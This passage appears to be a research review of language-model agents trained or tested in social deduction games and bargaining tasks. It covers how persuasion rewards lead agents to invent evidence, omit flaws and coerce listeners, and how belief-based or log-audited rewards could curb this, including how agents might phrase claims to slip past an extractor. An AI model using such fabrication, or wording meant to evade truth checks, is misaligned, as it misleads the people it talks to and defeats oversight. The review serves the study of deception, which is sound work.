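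There is some evidence that training makes agents better at deceiving. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compared 18 models in its own version of the game and found that those trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model learned Werewolf by playing every role against itself, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Trained werewolves that survived to the end of the game posed as plausible villager roles in about 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those the villagers eliminated earlier. But werewolves must deceive to win and crewmates don't have to, so neither result shows that a larger or better-trained crewmate would invent evidence against the right player.

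An experimenter could separate the two explanations using the log Sarkar and colleagues already had. Memory errors should implicate innocent players about as often as the speaker's suspect, whereas claims invented to persuade should mostly implicate the suspect. It would also help to train models of several sizes, with and without the speaking reward, and count each model's false claims.

Until someone does this, the most plausible account combines the two. Poor memory and practice at predicting observations would produce the false details, and the speaking reward would favour the ones that appear in successful accusations. A larger model might make fewer honest mistakes, but it would still be rewarded for inventing a sighting. Better listeners could reduce that reward. A crewmate that spent the whole time with Red, for example, could contradict a false report that Red was in another room.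 But listeners couldn't correct inventions about rooms that no other crewmate had visited, which is where a witness has the most to add.

The researchers considered the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game, so they called for work on optimising truthfulness. It isn't clear that truthful crewmates would lose many more games. In one sample discussion, the crew convicts the imposter with no evidence beyond two players insisting that "The Imposter is Player Green." A listener can learn how much weight to give such an unsupported suspicion, and a crewmate that admits it saw nothing could then still pass on most of what it knows. However, the speaking reward would give it no reason to admit this.

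### Separating reading from influence

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues separated the two halves of this training in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They worked mainly with Werewolf and Avalon. In Avalon, players secretly belong to a good or an evil side and vote on who goes on each mission. One player on the good side, called Merlin, knows who is evil. If the good side succeeds in its missions, the evil side can still win if its Assassin correctly names Merlin.

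They began by rewarding agents only for winning, while the other players used fixed models. Progress was erratic. In Werewolf the average reward reached about 0.88 but ended at 0.38, and in Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. When the researchers trained each Avalon role separately, only the Assassin improved steadily. It also became terse, agreeing with whatever the others proposed and focusing on the final guess at Merlin's identity. Sarkar and colleagues' silent crewmates had similarly stopped saying things that didn't help them win.

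The next reward was for inferring other players' hidden roles. An agent wrote down its beliefs about the roles, and the simulator scored them against the real ones. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 55% to 78% at identifying the players' sides in Avalon. The task is similar to the listening loss, and agents received no reward for what they said publicly. In four repeated runs in Werewolf, responses did not generally grow longer.

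Agents earned the influence rewards by changing what others did. In a short version of Werewolf, the trained agent played the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf wins. The Minion chose an innocent target and earned reward when the other players voted for that target instead of the werewolf. All five trained models got better at this, by 2.1% for Qwen3-4B up to 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's messages grew longer in all four repeated runs, while some other models' messages hardly changed in length.

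In the Avalon version, the other players voted on a proposed team, read one message from the trained agent, and voted again. The agent earned reward if the vote had the desired result, and also for votes that moved in that direction. The share of votes with the desired result rose by 10.6% to 21.3%. DeepSeek-7B achieved this with shorter messages, so persuasion did not require long ones.

This before-and-after comparison resembles the speaking reward in Among Us, but Sarkar and colleagues rewarded crewmates only for moving others towards the truth about the imposter. In the influence tasks, the goal was whatever result suited the agent's side, which for the Minion was a false belief. Unlike a general reward for persuasion, the crewmates' reward therefore guarded against misleading listeners about who the imposter was, although it didn't cover the evidence they gave.

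Trying to influence others can also backfire when an agent misjudges the situation. Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B, without any training, to plan how it would influence the other players in Werewolf, and its win rate on the good side fell from 21% to 12%. When they also prompted it to infer the hidden roles, the rate rose to 34%.

For full games the researchers combined the two rewards and trained all the players on one side together:

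R = λ₁R_read + λ₂R_inf + λ₃R_aux − λ₄P_fmt − λ₅P_leak

R_aux rewards useful events such as voting out an adversary, and P_fmt penalises answers in the wrong format. P_leak penalises a player for revealing hidden information that the rules forbid it to share, such as private knowledge about its team. This penalty can apply even when the statement is true. No term penalises a statement for being false.

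Training with the combined reward made the agents win far more often. In six-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. In the nine-player game, it won between 72% and 96% of games against nine opposing models, most of them larger or available only through a company's servers. Blinded raters scored the trained agents' influence and coordination at 2.70 out of 5, up from 1.54 before training. Their resemblance to human play improved only from 1.64 to 2.00, which could be due to chance. The agents still repeated accusations, changed their suspicions abruptly and spoke in mechanical patterns. The paper describes the raters as human but mentions an "evaluator model family" in one of its checks, so a language model may have supplied some of the ratings.

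Zhang and colleagues didn't count invented evidence either, and they acknowledge that they can't determine from their measures whether a message succeeded through evidence, repetition or confidence. They warn that a reward for persuasion may increase influence without making the resulting beliefs more accurate. They propose assessing whether the agent understands the situation correctly, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves a worthwhile common goal. A crewmate that correctly suspects Red, invents a sighting and gets Red voted out would pass all three checks. The researchers add that deployed systems may also need a truthfulness constraint, but none of the rewards they tested included one.

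## Penalising false beliefs left in the listener

The speaking reward in Among Us depended on one belief, the identity of the imposter, so a crewmate could invent evidence without penalty. A designer can extend the reward to more of the listener's beliefs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this for conversations about a short list of facts. They compared the listener's beliefs about each fact before and after the conversation, and trained a language model to leave the listener closer to the truth.

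### The speaker, the listener and four tasks

In their formal model, the world is a list φ of k features, each 1 if true and 0 if false. The speaker knows the whole list. At each turn it can tell the truth about a feature, lie about it or leave it out. The listener holds a belief about each feature and is naive, meaning that it believes what it hears. The speaker knows how the listener will respond.

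Language models played both parts in four tasks. In the first, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and see a house. The features are whether the house is big, is in a quiet neighbourhood, and has a garage, a basement or a backyard. Buyers want different combinations of these, and the researchers made sure the house never fully suited the buyer, so the seller usually had something to hide.

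In the second task, a nutritionist advises a patient on five habits that may or may not boost energy, such as exercise and drinking herbal tea. A white lie might benefit the patient. In the third, a charity worker asks a donor to give up some or all of a $2 bonus. The worker has five facts about the charity, some of them unflattering, such as that only 65% of donations go directly to helping children. The fourth is Lewis and colleagues' bargaining game with books, hats and balls.

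### Five measures of deception

Three of the measures that Abdulhai and colleagues compared are based on the speaker's words. A language model judges each utterance. For the deception count, it decides whether the utterance is meant to deceive. For the deception rating, it scores the utterance from 1 to 5. For the falsehood count, it decides whether the utterance gives deliberately false information.

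A speaker can do well on all three and still mislead. In one sample conversation, a customer who wants a light laptop with a touchscreen and long battery life asks a support agent about a model that has none of these. When the customer asks about the touchscreen, the agent praises a "vibrant, responsive panel". It also says the laptop fits easily into a backpack and most users get through the workday. The customer ends up believing that the laptop has all three features. The deception count and the deception rating for this conversation were both zero.

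The other two measures look at the listener. Deceptive regret, as the researchers calculate it in their examples, is the average amount by which the listener's beliefs change per utterance, in either direction. It therefore counts against a speaker who corrects a mistake. Their new measure, belief misalignment, takes the direction into account:

M = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

Here b₀ is the listener's list of beliefs before the speaker's first utterance, and bₙ is the list after the speaker's nth and last utterance. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between belief and truth across all features. M is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth and negative if it ends up closer.

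The formula comes from averaging the change in distance over all the speaker's utterances. If dₜ is the distance after utterance t, the sum of the changes is (d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (dₙ − dₙ₋₁), which simplifies to dₙ − d₀. A lie that the speaker takes back before the end therefore adds no penalty, even if it kept the buyer interested.

Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures with a seller who always tells the truth. The buyer starts out believing that all five features are true, although two are false. The distance starts at 2 and then goes to 2, 1 and 0, so M is −2/3. Deceptive regret counts 2, 3 and 1 changed beliefs, an average of 2. Scores generally run from 0 to 2.5, so the honest seller looks like one of the more deceptive ones by that measure.

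### When the seller leaves out the flaws

Suppose the listed features are a garage, a quiet street and a backyard, and the house has only the garage. Then φ = (1, 0, 0). If the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each, the distance from the truth is 1.5. If the seller mentions only the garage, the buyer's beliefs become (1, 0.5, 0.5), the distance falls to 1.0, and M is −0.5. The seller gets credit for informing the buyer and no penalty for leaving out the noise and the missing backyard.

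The seller would earn more by describing all three features in one utterance, which brings the distance to zero and M to −1.5. But if it uses one utterance per feature, the division by n brings M back to −0.5, which is no better than stopping after the garage. Dividing by n also lowers the penalty for lying at length. A seller that increases the distance by 2 gets a score of 1 if it speaks twice and 0.2 if it speaks ten times.

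All this assumes that the buyer draws no conclusion from the seller's silence. Other buyers would, and the score depends on what they conclude:

| What the buyer makes of the silence | Beliefs afterwards | Distance | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| The rest is probably fine too | (1, 0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| The seller must be hiding something | (1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | −1.3 |

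The seller's words are the same in each row. With the trusting buyer, the omission counts as deception once the buyer's belief in each of the two missing features rises above 0.75. With the suspicious buyer, silence does almost as well as full disclosure. A seller that trains with suspicious buyers could therefore learn that leaving out flaws is safe, and then mislead trusting buyers.

How trusting a model is can also depend on whom it is talking to. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, sellers trained by reinforcement learning faced a buyer that was left untrained. The sellers' honesty scores fell by 0.438 with one training algorithm and by 0.716 with another. With the first, the buyer's credulity score still rose by 0.455. With the second, the average deal closed slightly above the highest price the buyer should have accepted. A designer who tests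 a reward against one fixed buyer therefore can't assume that the buyer will stay equally wary as the seller changes.

### Reading the listener's beliefs

Sarkar and colleagues could read a crewmate's voting probabilities directly from the model. Abdulhai and colleagues had a judge model read the conversation and guess, as a whole number, what the listener believed about each feature. Every belief in the printed examples is 0 or 1, so a shift from 0.4 to 0.6 could count as a complete change of mind and a shift from 0.55 to 0.95 as no change.

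The researchers' examples suggest that the guesses can be wrong. They use a charity dialogue to show that belief misalignment catches omissions. The charity has not yet helped 100 children and doesn't have a team of ten employees and fifteen volunteers. The worker mentions neither fact, and the donor gives $1.50. The deception count is zero, while belief misalignment is 0.25, which the researchers describe as high for this task.

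But according to the recorded beliefs, the donor had both of these wrong before the worker said anything, so they add the same amount to the distance before and after and cancel out. The score rises because of two other beliefs. By the end, the judge records the donor as believing that the charity is new and has high costs, and that its next project is not a kitchen in Kenya, even though the worker had talked about the kitchen in six of its seven messages. The example therefore shows the opposite of what the researchers wanted, because the omissions did not affect the score and at least half of the increase looks like a misreading by the judge.

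Something similar happens in their nutrition example. In this version of the task, giving up carbohydrates boosts energy, and the patient correctly believes so at the start. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the patient's later false belief to a hedged remark about carbohydrates in the nutritionist's fourth message, but the recorded belief had already changed after the first message, which was only about protein. The judge's list of the patient's beliefs at that point exactly matches the patient's list of preferences, so the judge may have mistaken preferences for beliefs. After the last message, which recommends exercise, the judge records the patient as concluding that exercise doesn't work.

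Two dialogues are too few to estimate how often the judge makes such mistakes. The mistakes still matter because the training reward comes from the same kind of guess. A seller under training may learn to say whatever makes the judge report accurate beliefs, whether or not a buyer would hold them.

### Comparison with human ratings

On average, belief misalignment correlated fairly well with human ratings of deception (0.788). Twenty annotators rated 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant most deceptive. The other measures had lower correlations with these ratings: deceptive regret (0.738), the deception count (0.672), the falsehood count (0.609) and the deception rating (0.584).

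With 60 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval around 0.788 is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, if each dialogue counts once. The measure seems better than asking a judge to rate deceptiveness directly. Its lead over deceptive regret could easily be due to chance, even though deceptive regret doesn't distinguish informing from misleading.

A different check gives less reason for confidence. Abdulhai and colleagues prompted eight models either to lie to the buyer about the house or to be honest. Five of the eight scored higher on misalignment when told to be honest, the opposite of what one would expect. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B (further trained to follow instructions) scored 0.75 with the honest prompt and 0.47 with the lying one. The researchers suggest that safety training makes some models resist the instruction to lie, and that models trying to be truthful may add too many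 caveats. It is also possible that blatant lies failed to convince the buyer, or that the judge's guesses were too noisy, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

When the models were given neither instruction, the effect of instruction tuning depended on the task. In the house task it raised misalignment, from 0.37 to 0.49 for the smaller Llama model and from 0.20 to 0.67 for the larger one. In the nutrition task it lowered misalignment, from 0.44 to 0.13 for the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.33 for the larger. The researchers attribute this difference to models deceiving more when deception helps with the task, as it does for a seller with a mediocre house.

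### Training a seller to inform

Abdulhai and colleagues trained only on the house task. They used 9,700 pairs of dialogues and kept 2,400 for evaluation. The seller first learned by imitating dialogues, and some versions then went through one of three further training methods. KTO adjusts a model towards examples marked as good and away from those marked as bad. REINFORCE and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, for which the seller held whole conversations and received a reward at the end. The task reward in the table measures how well the seller did at its job:

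| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO against misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE against misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

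PPO reached 0.11, which is 77.6% below the instruction-tuned model's 0.49. The researchers are inconsistent about whether training began from the base model or the instruction-tuned one, but this makes little difference to the result, since the reduction compared with the base model is 74%.

They add that the reduction came "without significant sacrifice to task performance", but the table shows that the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Although the standard deviations are wide, at 0.21 and 0.26, they describe how much single dialogues vary. With that much variation, around 30 dialogues per model would be enough to make a drop of 0.13 statistically significant.

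The drop may have come from the training itself damaging the seller's ability to do the task, rather than from honesty. The seller trained with KTO purely for task reward also ended at 0.40, and it was no more informative than the base model. Every version trained beyond imitation lost about the same amount, whatever its goal. If the training is to blame, the experiment doesn't show how much honesty itself hurts a seller's performance, and better training might recover much of the loss. An honest seller should still lose some viewings, since some buyers would be wasting their time.

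Imitating filtered dialogues gave the best compromise, cutting misalignment to 0.25, about half the instruction-tuned model's score, with almost no loss of task reward. The table includes the combination of task reward and misalignment penalty, which corresponds to R = T + λG, only for KTO. The PPO seller's label suggests it was trained against misalignment alone, so it would have had no reward for getting the buyer to the house. A commercial seller would have that incentive, and the result doesn't show whether misalignment would stay low under it.

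The 77.6% figure also depends on how the researchers rescaled the scores. Raw misalignment in the house task mostly lies between −1 and 0.5, and they converted it to a scale from 0 to 1. If the conversion is linear over that range, a buyer whose beliefs don't get better or worse scores 0.67. The instruction-tuned seller's 0.49 would then mean that its buyers, on average, left the conversation somewhat better informed, and the PPO seller's 0.11 that its buyers learned the truth much faster. This is a real improvement, but the 77.6% drop in the score doesn't mean that training removed 77.6% of the deception.

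The claim about models trained with human feedback has the same problem. The researchers' abstract puts these models' deception at "a rate of 43%", but their project page also describes the figure as beliefs 43% away from the truth. That page describes belief misalignment as a discrepancy over all time steps and features, which sounds more like the average error in the listener's beliefs than the change from start to finish. The difference matters for omissions, because an average error would count against a seller who leaves the buyer's original mistakes uncorrected.

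A later conference version under a new title, *Deception in Dialogue*, repeats the headline figures, including the 77.6%.

### Accurate beliefs by any route

A reward based on belief misalignment covers every feature on the list, so a seller can't make up for leaving the buyer with a false belief about the garage by being right about whether the buyer should come. But like the speaking reward, it ignores how the listener came to its beliefs. If a seller makes up a story about a peaceful night on a street that really is quiet, it gets full credit, because the buyer's false belief about that night isn't on the list. A designer could add that belief, but can't list in advance everything a speaker might invent.

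Adding up the features also lets a seller offset a lie about one feature by telling the truth about others. If it lies about the noise but tells the truth about the garage and the basement, a buyer who started with beliefs of 0.5 ends up with one wrong belief instead of three uncertain ones, and the distance falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The distance falls even if the buyer only wanted a quiet street and is now worse off, because the formula gives each feature the same weight.

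Abdulhai and colleagues note that the features of real houses tend to go together, a complication they left out of their experiments. A seller can truthfully mention a house's many bathrooms and lead the buyer to assume, wrongly, that it has many bedrooms too. A seller can also lie that a small house with many bedrooms is big, and so give the buyer a correct belief about the bedrooms. If the list of scored features includes bedrooms but not size, this lie scores better than saying nothing.

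*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues at Microsoft and Princeton, 2026) examines the methods of persuasion directly. The researchers trained small Qwen models as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, each with a fixed set of evidence. A model playing the juror reported its probability of conviction, and the prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability over three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Unlike the rewards used by Sarkar and Abdulhai, this one did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty.

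For a juror who started at 10%, the average increase in belief produced by the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.49 to 0.86 during training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutors also misrepresented the evidence they had and used more coercive language, such as urging the juror to update its belief. The trained models also fabricated more in the house and nutrition tasks, which Wei and colleagues had not trained them on.

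A misalignment penalty would have discouraged the prosecutors from convincing jurors of falsehoods, but not from fabricating evidence against a guilty defendant. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 of their conversations and found that misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Logical argument also worked, and the reward did not distinguish it from those strategies.

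They therefore tried penalising unacceptable strategies as well as rewarding persuasiveness. The best balance between persuasiveness and honest methods came from telling the models which strategies were acceptable, training them briefly on clean examples, and subtracting reward when they used unacceptable ones. Penalising fabrication required a judge model to compare the prosecutor's claims with the evidence in the case.

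## Checking each claim against the game record

Wei and colleagues needed a judge model to spot fabrications because their evidence was ordinary text. In a game that logs every movement, a language model can turn players' free-form statements into claims that a program can look up, and the program can then do most of the checking. Yuan and colleagues built such an audit for QUACK, their game similar to Among Us. They used it only to evaluate agents, but a reward for true claims would need the same verdicts.

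### From a message to a verdict

In QUACK, five crewmates and one imposter move around ten rooms, joined by corridors that take one to three ticks (time steps) to cross. Each agent receives a map, a picture of its current room, a text summary of what it can see, and a running record of where it has been and whom it has met. In meetings, the agents take turns sending free-text messages. Crewmates are prompted to describe their route and whom they saw on it, so their messages contain many checkable claims.

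GPT-5.5 reads each message and lists claims of five types:

- location: a player was in a certain room, or passed through several rooms in order;
- sighting: the speaker saw another player in a certain room;
- activity: a player was doing a task, travelling or waiting;
- accusation: the speaker suspects a player of being the imposter;
- defence: the speaker vouches for a player.

Each location, sighting or activity claim includes a time in words, such as "this round" or "when I found the body". A deterministic program converts the time into a window of ticks and compares the claim with the log. For a location, it checks whether the player was in that room during the window. For a sighting, it checks whether the two players could see each other. For an activity, it looks up the logged tasks and movements.

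The program returns one of five verdicts: true, false, wrong room, near miss or unverifiable. "Wrong room" means the claim gives the right activity but the wrong place. A near miss is a claim about duration, such as "I was there the whole time", that was true only briefly. A claim is unverifiable if the log doesn't show whether it is true, and the published rates exclude these claims.

If a speaker makes up a sighting of Green in Storage and Green was in fact there, the program therefore rejects the claim only if the speaker could not have seen Green. If the speaker instead says "Green was in Storage", the program treats it as a location claim and accepts it.

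For accusations, the program records whether the suspect is the imposter and, separately, what evidence the accuser had. An accusation counts as directly observed if the accuser had the suspect in view, was at the scene of the killing, or called the meeting. The last condition is generous, since finding a body doesn't show who killed the victim.

### What the audit found

Yuan and colleagues tested three frontier vision-language models in 270 games, 30 for each of the nine combinations of crew model and imposter model. Averaged over all the games, crewmates got 15.1% of their checkable location and sighting claims wrong. The paper's abstract incorrectly attributes this figure to the strongest agent. The lowest rate for any crew model was 11.5%.

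| Model | Crew: games won | Crew: false location and sighting claims | Crew: unsupported accusations | Imposter: games won | Imposter: false claims of any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 12.2% | 32.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 12.1% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| All | 75.6% | 15.1% | 11.5% | 24.4% | 22.1% |

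A crew can win often while getting many details wrong. GPT-5.5 crews won 93.3% of their games against Claude imposters, even though 19.1% of their location and sighting claims were false. In another game, a GPT-5.5 crewmate said it had seen Diana alive in Security and watched her leave for Weapons, but she was already dead by then.

Of all accusations, 45.0% rested on direct observation and 43.4% on testimony, where another player had already named the suspect in that meeting. The remaining 11.5% had neither. Fewer than half of all accusations named the imposter. In one accusation that the program marked as unsupported, a crewmate admitted seeing nobody but suspected Bob "based on route and timing". That may have been sound reasoning from what the others had said about their movements.

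About a fifth of the imposters' checkable claims were false. Yuan and colleagues call the imposters' lying crude because near misses made up only 1.3% of the deceptive claims they counted. But only claims about duration can be near misses, so this measure would not capture most subtle lies, or true remarks that mislead. The prompt told imposters to mix real information with omissions, for which the program has no verdict.

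A false claim is also weak evidence that the speaker is lying. If four surviving crewmates and an imposter each make the same number of claims, at the average error rates in the table, the crewmates will make nearly three quarters of the false ones. Crews voted out the imposter after 75.2% of the meetings in which it told a checkable lie. But 69.1% of all ejections removed the imposter, so the lie may have done little to expose it.

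### How reliable the verdicts are

Human checks found few errors in the audit. A reviewer examined 200 random claims and found both the extraction and the verdict correct for 199. In another test, a human listed every claim in 20 messages, 223 in total, and GPT-5.5 had extracted 220 of them.

The choice of extractor still made a large difference. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 extract claims from the 30 games that GPT-5.5 had played against itself. It found 71.6 claims per game, compared with 60.4 when GPT-5.5 was the extractor. The messages and the checking program were the same, but the share of the crew's location and sighting claims found to be false rose from 12.4% to 21.4%. This increase is larger than any difference between the crew models in the table.

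If the additional claims were spread evenly over the types, about 70% of them would have to be false to explain the increase. Claude therefore probably also read some of the same sentences differently. Yuan and colleagues report no human check of Claude's extractions, so we can't tell which rate is more accurate. The breakdown of accusations hardly changed.

The comparison between models also has a problem. When Claude played against itself, 38.8% of the imposters' checkable claims were true and 11.2% were false, leaving half unaccounted for. There were no near misses, and wrong-room verdicts are unlikely to explain the missing half, because Claude's true and false claims as imposter add up to 100% against GPT-5.5 crews. Games in which the imposter made no checkable claim may have counted as zero on both measures. Claude's results as crew against Gemini show a similar gap, so its low error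 rate of 11.5% may partly be an artefact of this counting.

### Alibis and evasions in other versions of the game

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, evaluated 21 models from seven families over 8,718 games of AmongUs-X, another text version of Among Us. To measure how well an alibi matches the log, the thesis compares C, the set of rooms an agent mentions, with V, the set it visited:

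A = |C ∩ V| / |C ∪ V|

The score is 1 only if the agent names every room it visited and no others. A crewmate that visited five rooms and truthfully mentions two gets 0.4. An imposter that also visited five, mentions four of them and adds a false alibi gets 0.67. The formula ignores time, so an imposter that passed through Medbay earlier can claim to have been there during the murder without lowering its score. The models' average scores as crewmates ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, but many of the missing points could come from rooms they didn't mention.

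AmongUs-X also filters messages before the other players hear them, a step that involves no training. The filter looks for patterns in the text and compares some of them with the log. It gives 12 points for an alibi that the log supports and 5 for a sighting, and deducts 100 for a claim about a room the speaker never visited. An agent whose message scores below zero must rewrite it, up to twice.

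With the filter on, crewmates' hallucinations fell from 26.3% to 7.8% of messages, while imposters' deceptive alibis rose from 17.8% to 54.6%. The design encouraged these alibis, because the simulator gave imposters a choice of cover stories and the filter deducted 50 points if an imposter truthfully said it had been at the scene of its killing. The points would make a poor training reward even for crewmates, because a message can earn 8 points with a phrase such as "too far", apparently without any check of the actual distance.

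Memory made an even bigger difference. Crewmates that kept free-form notes had a hallucination rate of 64.5% per meeting, compared with 7.8% for those that kept a fixed-format record of rooms, companions and events. A designer who wants fewer false statements should therefore probably improve the agents' memory before training them with a new reward.

Mirakhor also compared crewmates' suspicion of the imposter before and after each meeting. For all 21 models, average suspicion rose after meetings. The simulator may have contributed, since it checked claims about location and could mark them in listeners' prompts as confirmed or as detected lies. Telling listeners the verdict is an alternative to rewarding the speaker, but it works only while the verifier is running.

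Many deceptive messages contain nothing that such a verifier could mark as false. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2 and had a Gemini model classify the messages. Of those it labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocations, meaning vague or noncommittal statements. Another 2.2% were falsifications, 0.7% concealed relevant facts, and the rest could not be classified. The type of deception had no reliable link with winning.

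Equivocation was the most common label for both crewmates and imposters, and a crewmate may be vague simply because it has little to report. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 messages, higher than the 73% agreement between the two humans. But the labels describe how a message reads, and readers often can't tell from the text alone whether the speaker is hiding something.

Gemini also classified 98% of all messages as directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." A verifier would have much less to check in these discussions than in QUACK, where agents are prompted for routes and sightings and GPT-5.5 found about six claims per message.

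### Scoring one message

A designer could turn the audit into a reward by counting the verdicts on each message. Let T be the number of true claims, F the number of false ones, including near misses and wrong rooms, and U the number of unverifiable ones. A simple score is

G = T − 2F − cU

where c is the charge for an unverifiable claim. With these weights, a claim that has probability p of being true earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, so guessing pays only when the speaker is right more than two thirds of the time.

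Suppose a crewmate says, "I was in Medbay, and Blue was there too. Before that I saw Red in Storage. Red seemed nervous and didn't want company." The log confirms both claims about Medbay. It also shows that Red was never in Storage, but not whether Red was nervous or wanted company. The message therefore has two true claims, one false claim and two unverifiable ones. The table compares this message with some alternatives, first ignoring unverifiable claims (c = 0) and then subtracting half a point for each (c = 0.5).

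| What the crewmate says | T | F | U | G if c = 0 | G if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| The same, but "Red was up to something" replaces the sighting | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only the claims about Medbay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the remarks about Red's mood | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If unverifiable claims carry no penalty, the crewmate scores the same whether it leaves Red out or replaces the invented sighting with an insinuation. The insinuation may turn the others against Red, so adding a reward for winning or for changing beliefs would make it the better choice. With a half-point penalty for unverifiable claims, the plain message scores highest of the five.

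The penalty also applies to an honest hunch that could help the crew. Neither scoring method gives a crewmate credit for saying "I saw nobody", because none of the five claim types covers it. A designer could add a type for that statement and easily check it against the log. Crewmates would then have a reason to admit that they had no evidence. The belief reward gave them no such reason and led them to invent evidence.

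To penalize vagueness, a designer would also have to change the instructions for QUACK's extractor. The extractor is currently prompted to leave out vague and unverifiable claims, so most insinuations would never reach the program and would go unpenalized even if c were large.

### Silence, mistakes and borrowed claims

If the penalty for false claims is too large, crewmates do best to stay silent, and the more often they are wrong, the lower that limit is. At QUACK's average error rate and a penalty of 2, a location or sighting claim would earn 0.849 − 2 × 0.151, or about 0.55 points, so speaking is better than silence. If the penalty exceeds 5.6, the average claim loses points, and a crewmate that can't tell its reliable memories from its unreliable ones does best to say nothing. With the 21.4% error rate that Claude's extraction produced, the limit would be 3.7.

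A crewmate can leave out memories it knows are doubtful, but some may be worth sharing. "I think I saw Red in Storage, but I'm not sure" could prompt another player to confirm the sighting. QUACK's extractor records the speaker's confidence only for accusations, so a hedged but mistaken sighting would be penalised as much as a confident lie. The designer could instead have agents attach a probability to each claim and penalise the squared difference from the truth, so that agents do best on average by reporting their honest probability. Crewmates would then lose only a little for a wrong claim made with low confidence, though they would have to talk less naturally.

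Extraction errors would change the agents' rewards and could change what they learn. In the games where Yuan and colleagues swapped extractors, the same location and sighting claims would earn an average of 0.63 points each with GPT-5.5 as the extractor and 0.36 with Claude. Training would also favour wording that gets past the extractor. For example, a crewmate might ask "Wasn't Red in Storage?" if the extractor tended to treat questions as containing no claim. Accuracy of 99.5% on ordinary messages therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on messages from agents trained against the extractor. A designer could use a second extractor, kept out of training, to look for such phrasing.

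Repeated testimony is also a problem because QUACK's pipeline removes duplicate claims within a message but not between messages. If one crewmate saw Red in Storage and three others repeat it as fact, the four of them earn four points for one observation. If the original claim was an imposter's lie, each repetition subtracts two points. "Blue says Red was in Storage" would be accurate, and a program could check it against the transcript, but QUACK has no claim type for reported speech.

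A penalty for unsupported accusations would also reward crewmates for waiting. The first player to voice a mere suspicion would be penalized, while everyone who agreed would escape the penalty because the suspect had already been named. Rewarding only the first witness to report an event would remove the incentive to repeat the report. However, independent confirmation is useful to the crew, so a second witness should still get some reward.

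### Imposters have to mislead

If this reward applied to every player, it would punish imposters for playing their role. With c = 0, an imposter could avoid the penalty by being vague about where it had been, so it would have even more reason to equivocate than the Llama agents, which had no truth reward. If vagueness were also penalized, the imposter would do better to say nothing or recite the true parts of its route. If the weight on G were large enough, it might stop trying to win.

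Exempting imposters from this check lets them lie, as the game requires, and gives crewmates practice with false testimony. Otherwise, crewmates could learn to believe everything they hear. But if one model plays both roles, the exemption trains it to tell the truth or lie depending on the role in its prompt. Using separate models avoids training the crewmates' model to lie. Truthful crewmates may also make imposters easier to find, since an evasive answer stands out when everyone else gives a precise route.

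### What researchers have trained so far

All the results from QUACK, AmongUs-X and the Llama games come from evaluating agents or changing their prompts, memory or messages. A limited search found no study that trained agents on verdicts about individual claims in a group discussion. The closest training work checks other things, such as guesses about hidden roles.

In *AVCORP*, for example, one of the revised rewards scores the model on every pair of one Evil and one Good player. The model gets full credit if it suspects the Evil player more and half credit if it suspects both equally. The model also writes a statement, but this reward doesn't check whether the statement is true. Wei and colleagues penalised fabricated claims during training, but not in a group discussion.

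Some researchers who audit agents deliberately keep the results out of automatic training. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Werewolf players' actions with a separate record of what the evidence suggested about each role. They used the mismatches to propose strategy changes, which a person had to review because they considered the result of a single game too noisy to learn from safely. Verdicts on individual claims would be less noisy but would still contain the extractor's mistakes.

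*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains agents on what they write about the world, though apparently not in a group discussion. Before each action, the agent states its belief, and part of the reward depends on how this compares with the exact belief the simulator calculates. The agent learns to answer or keep working according to the belief it stated. The paper combines several scores because one of them, used alone, "would teach the agent to hedge".

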